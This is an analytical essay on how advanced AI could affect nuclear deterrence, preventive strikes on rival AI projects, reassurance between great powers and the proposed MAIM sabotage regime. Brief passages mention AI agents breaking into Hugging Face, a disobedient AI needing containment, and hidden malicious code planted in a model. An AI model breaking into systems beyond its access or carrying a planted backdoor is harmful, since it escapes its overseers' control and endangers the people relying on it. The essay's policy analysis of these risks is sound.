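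Others have announced the end of mutual assured destruction before. In Foreign Affairs' *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press declared that an era of American dominance had begun, because Russia's arsenal was decaying and China's remained small. They renewed the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In between, Russia had begun work on its Poseidon nuclear torpedo, which Fearon attributes partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. This supports his view that threatened states find countermeasures, but in this case they had nearly two decades to do so.

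### Getting rich instead

The leader in AI might try to outgrow its nuclear-armed rivals, but a much larger economy may give it little leverage over them. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on matters Russia cares about. China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's. If the American economy grew by 30% a year and China's by 5%, the United States would need about 11 years to gain the same 15 to 1 advantage over China. If the American economy doubled every year, it would need between three and four. Both figures assume that China gets none of the benefits of AI.

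Wealth could still help the leading state to disarm a rival. A state with 15 times its rival's resources can afford to spend ten dollars on defence for each dollar the rival spends on missiles. A weak point in Fearon's argument is that he treats economic growth and the nuclear balance as largely separate. But money may not be enough. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, and it is still uncertain whether they could reliably defend against even its small arsenal.

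AI could also affect conventional war. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. The exception, at least in the short run, would be a state that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. A lead in AI might therefore decide who holds Taiwan without letting either power dominate the other, because invading a nuclear state would be dangerous even with a better army.

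For these reasons Fearon considers costly arms racing and pre-emptive attacks unjustified. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons and spread distrust through propaganda. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself, so his argument does not address loss of control.

### Fear can do the damage alone

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments could still panic, a danger that other contributors to the Perry World House volume stress. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are correct. Miles Brundage, who expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period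 of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because states would know how they compared with their rivals. But even with openness about commercial models, China would not know whether the US Navy could find its submarines.

In a crisis, this uncertainty would shorten the time leaders have to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Leaders who trust their submarines and mobile launchers to survive an attack can wait until it is over, find out what happened and then decide how to respond. But if they expect to lose those weapons, they must decide before the missiles land, and detecting and confirming the launch will take up some of the 30 minutes. If they fear an attack from nearby submarines, they may have less than ten minutes. Leaders could face this pressure even if the enemy were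 unable to disarm them, as long as they thought it might be able to.

According to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's essay, states that feared for their command systems might prepare to launch faster by reducing the number of steps needed to retaliate or letting lower-ranking officers give the order. Each measure makes the deterrent harder to disable but also makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the more secure states consider their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt military AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

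The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that the expectation of a permanent lead in AI could destabilise relations between states before anyone builds superintelligence. Leaders who expected AI to spread gradually would probably treat it as ordinary technological competition.

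The leading state would struggle to reassure its rivals even if it wanted to. To prove that its AI could not find Chinese submarines, the United States would have to reveal how it looks for them, and China could still suspect that a better system existed or would arrive with the next model. Pimpale suggests a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he doubts that the leading state would have any reason to sign. A state that felt threatened could build more weapons, though by his figures each new silo might cost it more than the leading state would spend to defeat it. The threatened state would then have a reason to act early against the AI project itself, because sabotage would achieve little once the leading state had trained its most capable systems.

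## When would a state attack to stop a rival's project?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could attack it, but war is destructive, and both sides can usually do better with a deal. James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). If two states roughly agree on each side's chances of winning, they can divide what they are fighting over in proportion to those chances and avoid the losses of war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80% of the expected spoils, both would be better off than if they fought.

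Governments may still fight because each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't. Each also has a reason to exaggerate both, so they may never agree on the odds of winning. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other's forces, and most of the argument about AI depends on this problem.

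### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods, and if they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. One state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance from the next period onwards, because its rival is about to finish a powerful AI. Fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state (0.5 × 10), minus its losses from the war.

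To avoid war, the rival could give up everything in the first period, which is worth 1 to the declining state. After that, the declining state would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a war, so the rival would have no reason to offer it more than 0.1 per period, or 0.9 over the nine periods left. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, and it does better to fight unless its losses from war would exceed 3.1.

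Both states would prefer an even split for all ten periods, which would give the declining state 5 without a war. But once the AI is finished, nothing would make the rival keep handing over half. The declining state can foresee this, so it has to turn down the offer even if the rival is sincere.

Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that shifts in power lead to war when they are large and rapid. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to it, and it would fight only if war cost it less than 0.4. A slow decline is safer still, even if it ends lower than in the original example. If the chance fell by 0.05 each period until it reached 0.05, and the rival gave up everything in the first period, the declining state could expect 1 + (9 × 0.45), or 5.05, more than it could get from a war that cost nothing. A rival that rises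 slowly can spread its concessions over many periods. An intelligence explosion would resemble the sudden drop, while AI that took decades to change armies and economies would resemble the slow decline.

Unlike population growth, an AI project is a deliberate choice. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in "Known Unknowns" (2014) that a state would not start a weapons programme if its rival could see it clearly and would fight to stop it. War then becomes likely mainly when the evidence is poor, because a state may build in the hope that nobody notices, or its rival may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Preventive attack was widely debated in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (RAND, 2006), and two years later the country invaded Iraq, largely over weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. States could make the same mistake about AI, since a data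 centre looks much the same from above whether it runs a shopping site or trains a superintelligence.

### Who starts preventive wars

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the states that start major wars are usually dominant military powers that expect a steep and irreversible decline. A rising state is better off waiting. The most dangerous state is one whose army is stronger than its economy and population can support in the long run. In 1914 Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people and was rearming, and German generals expected to lose their advantage by about 1917. Copeland believed that this was why Germany's leaders chose war. Many historians give more weight to alliances and miscalculation, so the case is better evidence that fear of decline can contribute to a war than that it can cause one by itself.

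If the United States were about to build superintelligence, China would be the declining state, but it would also be the weaker one. Copeland expected clearly inferior states to avoid major wars, though he thought a nearly equal state might start one if there were only two great powers. Japan was much weaker than the United States in 1941, when the American oil embargo left it with reserves for about two years. Its leaders attacked while they still had fuel to fight, even though the American economy was far larger. American restrictions on chips are much milder than that embargo, since China makes chips of its own, but they could still give China a reason to act early.

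### When a limited strike pays

A government would probably not respond to an AI project by starting a full-scale war. It might instead hack or bomb the data centres and hope that the conflict ended there. The following variables determine whether such a strike is worth the risk:

- *s* is the chance that the strike works.
- *q* is the chance that the project would have given its owner dominance.
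- *L* is the loss to the attacker if that happened.
- *e* is the chance that the strike leads to a major war.
- *W* is the cost of that war.
- *k* is the direct cost of the strike.

The strike pays if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *e* × *W* + *k*.

Suppose *L* and *W* are both 100, *q* is 0.3, *e* is 0.1 and *k* is 2. A strike with a 50% chance of working prevents an expected loss of 15 and causes an expected loss of 12, so it is worthwhile. With a 20% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 6 and still causes one of 12. It breaks even at 40%. If officials thought the project had only a 10% chance of bringing dominance, even a strike certain to work would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of 10 and cause one of 12.

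Secret sabotage is easier to justify. If it reduced the chance of a major war to 2%, the expected loss would fall from 12 to 4, and sabotage with a 20% chance of working would be worthwhile. A state would therefore have reason to try hacking or bribery long before it considered missiles, provided these methods could do enough damage.

The formula treats a strike as either stopping a project or failing, but many strikes would only delay it. A delay is worth less than a complete success unless the attacker can use the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

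The best time to strike depends on how fast the chance of success is falling. With the numbers above and a 50% chance of success, striking now has an expected gain of 3. Suppose that in six months, spies could find out for certain whether the project would bring dominance. There is a 70% chance that they would find it would not, and the state would not strike. Otherwise, it would. If the chance of success had fallen to 30% by then, the strike would have an expected gain of 18 (30 − 12). Since there is only a 30% chance that the state would need to strike, the expected gain from waiting is 5.4, which is better than striking now. But if the chance of success had fallen to 15%, the expected gain from waiting would be 0.9, which is worse than striking now.

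A government has time to gather evidence if it expects a rival's project to advance slowly. If it expects an intelligence explosion, or thinks the developers will soon copy the system to many places, it may attack on suspicion.

### What RAND found about the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine these pressures in a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set aside whether AGI is technically close and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. RAND published a later version of the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes Burdette and Demelash's variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

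The size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power matter most. The RAND paper finds an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive fast and give the first country a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Powell made the same point about shifts in power in general.

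A state must also believe an attack would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous sites, a rival knows what to hit, so RAND recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. These measures would help protect a project once they were complete, but a rival that saw the work in progress might strike before it was finished. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it began operating, partly because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. Dispersal would also make an agreement harder to verify.

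An attack risks retaliation, damage to trade, the anger of other governments and escalation. These risks vary greatly with the method. A government might accept the consequences of a cyberattack but not those of a missile strike on another country's territory, particularly if that country has nuclear weapons.

Leaders are also more likely to attack if they think conflict is inevitable, either because they expect war anyway or because they expect the rival to make unacceptable demands once it is stronger. The formula for a limited strike should count only the risk of war that the strike adds. If officials put the chance of a major war at 10% with a strike and 8% without one, the strike adds only 2 percentage points, and its expected loss falls from 12 to 4. A long quarrel over Taiwan could therefore make an attack on a data centre seem less reckless, even if nothing about the AI had changed.

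Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is reasonable, because leaders would have to believe both that AGI will leave them permanently at an enemy's mercy and that they can prevent this by force without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway. But the two beliefs may be less independent than they look, since a government frightened enough to hold the first might persuade itself of the second.

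They also find, more surprisingly, that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One reason is that a country with AGI knows how useful it is, while a country without it would have to attack a strong opponent on a guess. AGI might also give its owner better weapons for the attack and better protection against retaliation. Copeland's theory also predicts that attacks come from the stronger side. One reason for doubt is that a state that loses its monopoly may only return to parity, which is much less frightening than being dominated. The finding also means that American leaders have to consider that the United States might launch a preventive attack, as well as China.

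### What leaders believe

If the risk of an attack depends on what leaders believe, convincing them that AGI will transform the world may make an attack more likely. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because leaving a government uninformed also seems foolish.

Doubt about the effect of a rival's AI can make a declining state much less willing to attack. In the example with ten periods, suppose the state thinks there is only a 30% chance that the AI will reduce the state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1, and a 70% chance that it will stay the same. Its expected chance of winning later is then 0.38, and peace is worth up to 4.42. It would fight only if war cost it less than 0.58, compared with 3.1 when it was sure of the reduction.

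RAND exercises about the day after AGI arrives, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), provide a little evidence that beliefs matter in practice. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. But people in an exercise risk nothing by being bold, and those who already distrusted China may have been readier to see AGI as decisive.

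Another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, classifies the preventive actions that states might take against a rival's AI. According to an Argentine defence university's notice of the paper, uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or close the danger is. The calculation about timing suggests that doubt favours waiting as long as a government can still act later, and attacking when it fears that it can't.

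Leaders' ignorance of superintelligence is a poor safeguard against an attack. A president who first took superintelligence seriously when a rival was weeks away from building it would have almost no time to check the intelligence reports or negotiate. A leader who had understood the possibility years earlier might be more frightened, but would have more ways to respond.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

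The best historical record of preventive attack on a technology concerns nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), they found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the weapons was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences.

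All three conditions would apply to the United States if China were close to superintelligence. The two countries fought each other in Korea, they disagree about much of the world, and China is a one-party state. On this evidence, China would have less reason to attack an American project, since the United States is a democracy. The study is a limited guide to AI because many of its cases are plans that no one carried out, so it partly measures when states consider attacking, not when they attack. Also, none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both can.

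#### The Soviet programme

Burdette and Demelash worry most about a state being the only owner of a revolutionary weapon, as the United States was between 1945 and 1949. Some Americans wanted to preserve this monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that a realistic country would destroy any untrustworthy state's ability to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat.

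The United States didn't attack, for several reasons. It had only around 50 bombs in 1948, and a war would probably have let the Soviet army overrun Western Europe. American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet programme was or how far it had got. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper by President Truman's advisers, rejected preventive war partly because it would be repugnant to many Americans.

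In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered privately whether his duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his administration later rejected the idea.

#### The Chinese programme

John F. Kennedy was much more interested in stopping China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help restrain the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev didn't take up the idea. American planners considered air strikes, sabotage and an attack by Taiwanese forces, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed from declassified records in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000).

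In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He thought a strike might miss undiscovered facilities and would probably only delay China's program. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

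The Americans were also wrong about when China would test a bomb and what it would be made of. That August, they had judged that the test would probably not come before the end of the year. They expected a plutonium bomb, and learned from the fallout that China had used enriched uranium. A strike designed around the plutonium programme might therefore have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact.

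Five years later, the Soviet Union considered its own attack on China. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China already had a few nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not strike. This is perhaps the closest precedent for a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's technology, although the diplomat may only have meant to frighten China.

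#### How far the record applies to AI

These cases suggest that war over AI is unlikely. Powerful states repeatedly had the motive and the means to attack but held back, mostly because they doubted that a strike would work and feared what would follow. The American and Chinese governments would have the same doubts about striking each other's AI projects, and both now have enough nuclear weapons to make a mistake catastrophic.

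But the Americans of 1964 also thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, because their own arsenal would still deter China from using it. If a state firmly believed that superintelligence would disarm every rival, it could not count on deterrence in this way. It would lose one of the strongest reasons for its past restraint, and any further restraint would depend on the others.

Israel has behaved differently from the United States in these cases. It attacked a reactor in Syria in 2007 as well as the one in Iraq, and in June 2025 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites, followed by the United States. Israeli leaders described the programmes they struck as threats to their country's survival, and none of the target countries had nuclear weapons. An attack seems more likely when a state fears for its survival and its target can't retaliate on a large scale. China and the United States could come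 to fear each other's AI projects in the same way, but each would have to expect large-scale retaliation unless AI had already undermined nuclear deterrence.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into defences that make it likely to fail, threats of retaliation, and rewards or reassurance that make peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation are less suited to deterring covert sabotage than a missile strike, because a government might not be able to tell who had corrupted its software or killed one of its engineers, or even whether anyone had. Rewards could include sharing technology, which would reduce the rival's fear of being left behind but also the leader's advantage.

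*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" for the worst fear of a state that is behind in the AI race, which is that the leader will use its AI to threaten that state's survival. The paper examines in detail how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not do this, even if it became able to. The fear could extend to companies' projects because, according to a finding the paper cites, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

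An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe for two reasons. First, a decisive advantage would be worth so much that a loss which seems large today might not deter a government from seizing it. Second, American intentions could change, through an election or because power changed the country's leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* includes a simple model of the second problem. Suppose a rival would lose *c* by fighting a preventive war and *V* if the United States used its advantage against it, and that a restrained American leader has a probability *p* of turning aggressive. The rival holds off only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. With *c* at 20 and *V* at 100, it attacks if it thinks the probability is above 20%.

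In the model, the attack always stops the leader. If it worked only half the time and had the same downsides for the rival, the rival would tolerate a chance of up to 40% before attacking. Defences and reassurance can therefore support each other, because a leader whose project is hard to destroy needs less of its rival's trust to avoid an attack.

### What kinds of promise could work

In the models of Patell and Guest, a state cannot convince a rival of its good intentions by spending money. Costly gestures are convincing in many disputes because only a sincere state would pay for them. Here, an aggressive state would pay even more willingly than a restrained one, because it gets to dominate everyone if it avoids being attacked for long enough.

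A public promise that would be embarrassing to break is a little better. But it would restrain an aggressive government only if the embarrassment hurt that government at least as much as dominance would benefit it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained by it, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them.

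More binding arrangements would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely without depriving Americans of the computing power. But it is unclear how many chips would be enough, and a country willing to overpower China might also be willing to take its chips back by force. To do so, it would at least have to act against the host and the rival at once, before the host could destroy the chips.

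The United States could also try to make it impossible to trample on a rival's sovereignty. Its developers could train their models to refuse to help do so, or build weapons that switch themselves off over a rival's territory. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo such training. China would also need proof that the United States had no unrestricted model in a secret data centre. Research that looks harmless, such as work on new materials, could still lead to weapons.

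Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the exceptions that let a president hide covert action from most members of the intelligence committees. The government could limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI and appoint officials with a record of restraint. These steps are a small burden compared with a war, but they might backfire, for example if a new rule about AI weapons convinced Beijing that such weapons were on the way.

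Patell and Guest concede that none of this would reassure a rival that was certain it was about to be overpowered. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure, which seems the more realistic case. Suppose Chinese officials thought there was a 60% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 70% chance that it would then use it against China. The combined chance is about 25%, above the 20% at which the rival in the example attacks. If reassurance lowered the last figure only to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 18%. The promise might also need to last only a few years, if China expected to catch up by then.

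Patell and Guest say the purpose of this is to protect Americans from a war, though critics might call it a concession to an adversary. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's projects.

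Mutual restraint would require China to reassure the United States as well. Patell and Guest write mainly about American promises and leave other countries' promises to future research. Several of their suggestions would be hard to copy in China, where no independent legislature could object to a first strike and a leader who broke his word would not face an election or a free press.

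## Could sabotage stop a project, and would the threat of it deter one?

Promises may not reassure a frightened rival, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats of sabotage. Under their regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government that expects its rivals to wreck its project before it is finished should see little point in starting it.

Sabotage might do too little damage to stop a determined state, or the threat of it might not change anyone's plans. These two failures are connected, because a government won't give up a project for fear of sabotage that it expects the project to survive.

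### How MAIM is meant to work

A state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories, as intelligence agencies already do. If it found a destabilising project, it could use hackers or insiders to tamper with it secretly, so that the AI turned out worse than its developers expected. If that didn't work, it could attack openly, first with cyberattacks on data centres and then with physical strikes. The last step is wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival gets a chance to back down before each new step. Delaney adds extreme options, such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above a country to destroy its electronics, but considers them much less likely than cyberattacks.

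According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because each could sabotage the other's projects fairly easily. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents say only that they expect it to become the default. This more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because there is no publicly confirmed case of the United States or China sabotaging the other's AI development. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why there have been no threats or sabotage so far, apart from export controls. Sabotage may have happened in secret, but it would not deter anyone who didn't know about it.

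MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. Nuclear powers let each other keep their weapons and promise to retaliate if anyone uses them. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because it requires both sides to be able to. He is right about the difference, so the long nuclear peace is not much evidence that MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that they have to argue for it from the features of AI itself.

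They also propose ways to make the regime more stable. Governments would tell each other which activities alarm them and how they might respond. They would allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer apps. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance.

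Delaney points out that this last measure means anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because good enough security would stop foreign spies from seeing the work and leave missiles as the only way to intervene. But defences that Chinese intelligence can get through may also let in criminals, and some of the controls that keep hackers out of a laboratory also help to contain a disobedient AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would be hard to persuade a government to leave such weaknesses in place on purpose.

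### What earlier sabotage and strikes achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in 2009 and 2010. It is the usual model for secret sabotage of an AI project. MIRI says the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration believed the campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but that some experts were sceptical. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing.

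Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 was much more thorough, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, argued in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. Inspectors discovered how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq still had no bomb by then, so the raid may have gained some time, but it also moved the work to places that Israel couldn't see.

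In the most successful case, Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not replace it. Syria had relied on North Korean help to build the reactor, and four years after the attack Syria was in a civil war. A state with many experts of its own would find it easier to start again.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including a plant buried under a mountain at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Eight months after the bombing, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, citing the nuclear programme as one of their reasons.

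Except in Syria, these attacks delayed a programme by anything from months to a few years, and the attacker then had to decide whether to attack again. They destroyed buildings and machines much more reliably than knowledge or material. Iran's missing uranium is like a trained AI model in that each takes an enormous facility to produce but is small enough to move and hide.

The war of 2026 also included the first confirmed military attacks on large commercial data centres. In March, Amazon's cloud business reported that drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings, cut power and caused fires, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

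Such attacks are cheap. Iran's Shahed drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and its ballistic missiles cost $1 million to $2 million, less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Iran could launch enough at once to overwhelm a target's defences. A hundred drones would cost at most $5 million, while the largest AI data centres cost billions.

The strikes in the Gulf show that data centres are easy to damage and that a state at war may well hit them. They are weaker evidence about China and the United States. Iran was already under attack, and it hit buildings in nearby countries that had no nuclear weapons. China would have to reach sites thousands of kilometres away, in a nuclear-armed country with which it was at peace.

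### What would an attack on an AI project destroy?

The United States has far more computing power than China, so it has more to lose to sabotage but also more to fall back on. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. China's data centres are spread across many sites, however. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that at least 150 new Chinese data centres were running by the end of 2024, and that much of their capacity was idle.

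The number of sites that can train the best models matters more to an attacker than the total. In the United States, these are mostly a few huge campuses in places such as Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas. An attack on those few could halt the leading projects for a while, but the attacker might have to hit hundreds more sites to keep the projects from resuming elsewhere.

Suppose an attack destroyed five campuses holding 40% of a country's AI chips, including all those the leading company used. If that company had been using a fifth of the country's chips, the government could replace all of them from the 60% that survived. Taking over those chips, connecting them and restarting the work could delay the project by months, but probably not years. Companies are also learning to train one model across several sites. In 2025 Microsoft said it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta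 for this purpose.

Secret tampering could in theory achieve more with less violence, because the victim might waste months on a model that never worked properly. But developers watch a model's performance closely and save copies while they train it. MIRI argues that if they noticed tampering, they could go back to a copy from before it began and lose only the progress since then. This is harder if they can't tell when it began. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model for anything important, even if the claim was a bluff.

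A model that someone has secretly corrupted may behave in ways that neither its developers nor the saboteur expected. A rival that sabotaged a project because it feared a loss of control could therefore make that loss more likely.

An attacker has less to gain once training is finished. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive, so an attacker who struck a data centre could not be sure of destroying every copy. But the owner would still need many chips to run the model, and far more to run hundreds of thousands of copies doing AI research. Destroying data centres could therefore still slow an intelligence explosion.

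A rival could also steal the weights, which is less aggressive than attacking the project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that this might keep it competitive. One of MAIM's defenders replied that theft is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the lead that makes a project threatening. This stretches the meaning of "sabotage", but the point is sound. However, the stolen model would have any hidden flaws the original had, so two governments could lose control of the same system instead of one.

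Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months, so a delay of a few months could matter. If sabotage held up the leading American companies for ten months and China carried on as before, China would end up three months ahead. But the United States could do the same to China, and if each lost ten months, the American lead would not change.

### Would a government give up because of the threat?

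Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. They argued that even a believable threat might not deter a state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed. Either way it would lack superintelligence, but if it continued the project, it might succeed.

Suppose success is worth *V* to a state and holding back is worth *U*. The chance that sabotage stops the project is *s*, and *K* is what the state loses by trying, whether or not it succeeds. The state will race if

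(1 − *s*) × *V* − *K* > *U*.

With *V* at 100, *K* at 10 and *U* at 0, the state races unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of working. Judging by Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran, a chance that high looks unachievable.

Rivals could strengthen the threat in two ways. The first is to threaten more damage. If they would also attack power stations, ports or military bases, *K* might rise to 60, and a 40% chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter it. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which inflicts harm even if the action succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous. Abecassis thinks MAIM can't deter through denial alone and would have to rely on punishment.

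The second is to make holding back more attractive. If the two countries agreed to develop AI slowly together, each thought this was worth 40, and *K* was again 10, then a 50% chance of sabotage working would be enough to deter them. Threats are therefore a much stronger deterrent when they come with a deal that the other side could accept.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can help even if a state keeps racing. Rivals could direct their threats at the riskiest methods, above all letting AI design its own successors without human help, and so push developers towards safer ones. A state that wanted to protect its project would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. If it kept building in secret behind those defences and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider stronger action.

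The reply is persuasive about the choice of methods. A company choosing between a fast, secretive approach and a slower one that outsiders can inspect might well choose the second if it expected foreign interference with the first. The inference about intentions is much weaker, since a state might harden its data centres only because its rivals had threatened to attack them, and RAND recommends hardening for defensive reasons. If rivals treat hardening as a sign of aggression, their threat could create an excuse for the war it was meant to prevent.

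### Too many targets, and too much to lose

Mazarr restates the objection that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI is easier to sabotage than this implies. The most advanced projects' data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on its models.

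They are right about the next year or two, since a state that only wanted to delay the leader wouldn't need to hit hundreds of targets. But they are describing how easy it is to interrupt AI development, and the RAND critics are asking whether anyone can stop it. The weaknesses also won't last, because companies are improving their security and spreading out their training, and a government that took the threat seriously would pay them to do both faster. Much of the supply chain runs through Taiwan, so cutting it off would hurt nearly everyone, probably including the attacker.

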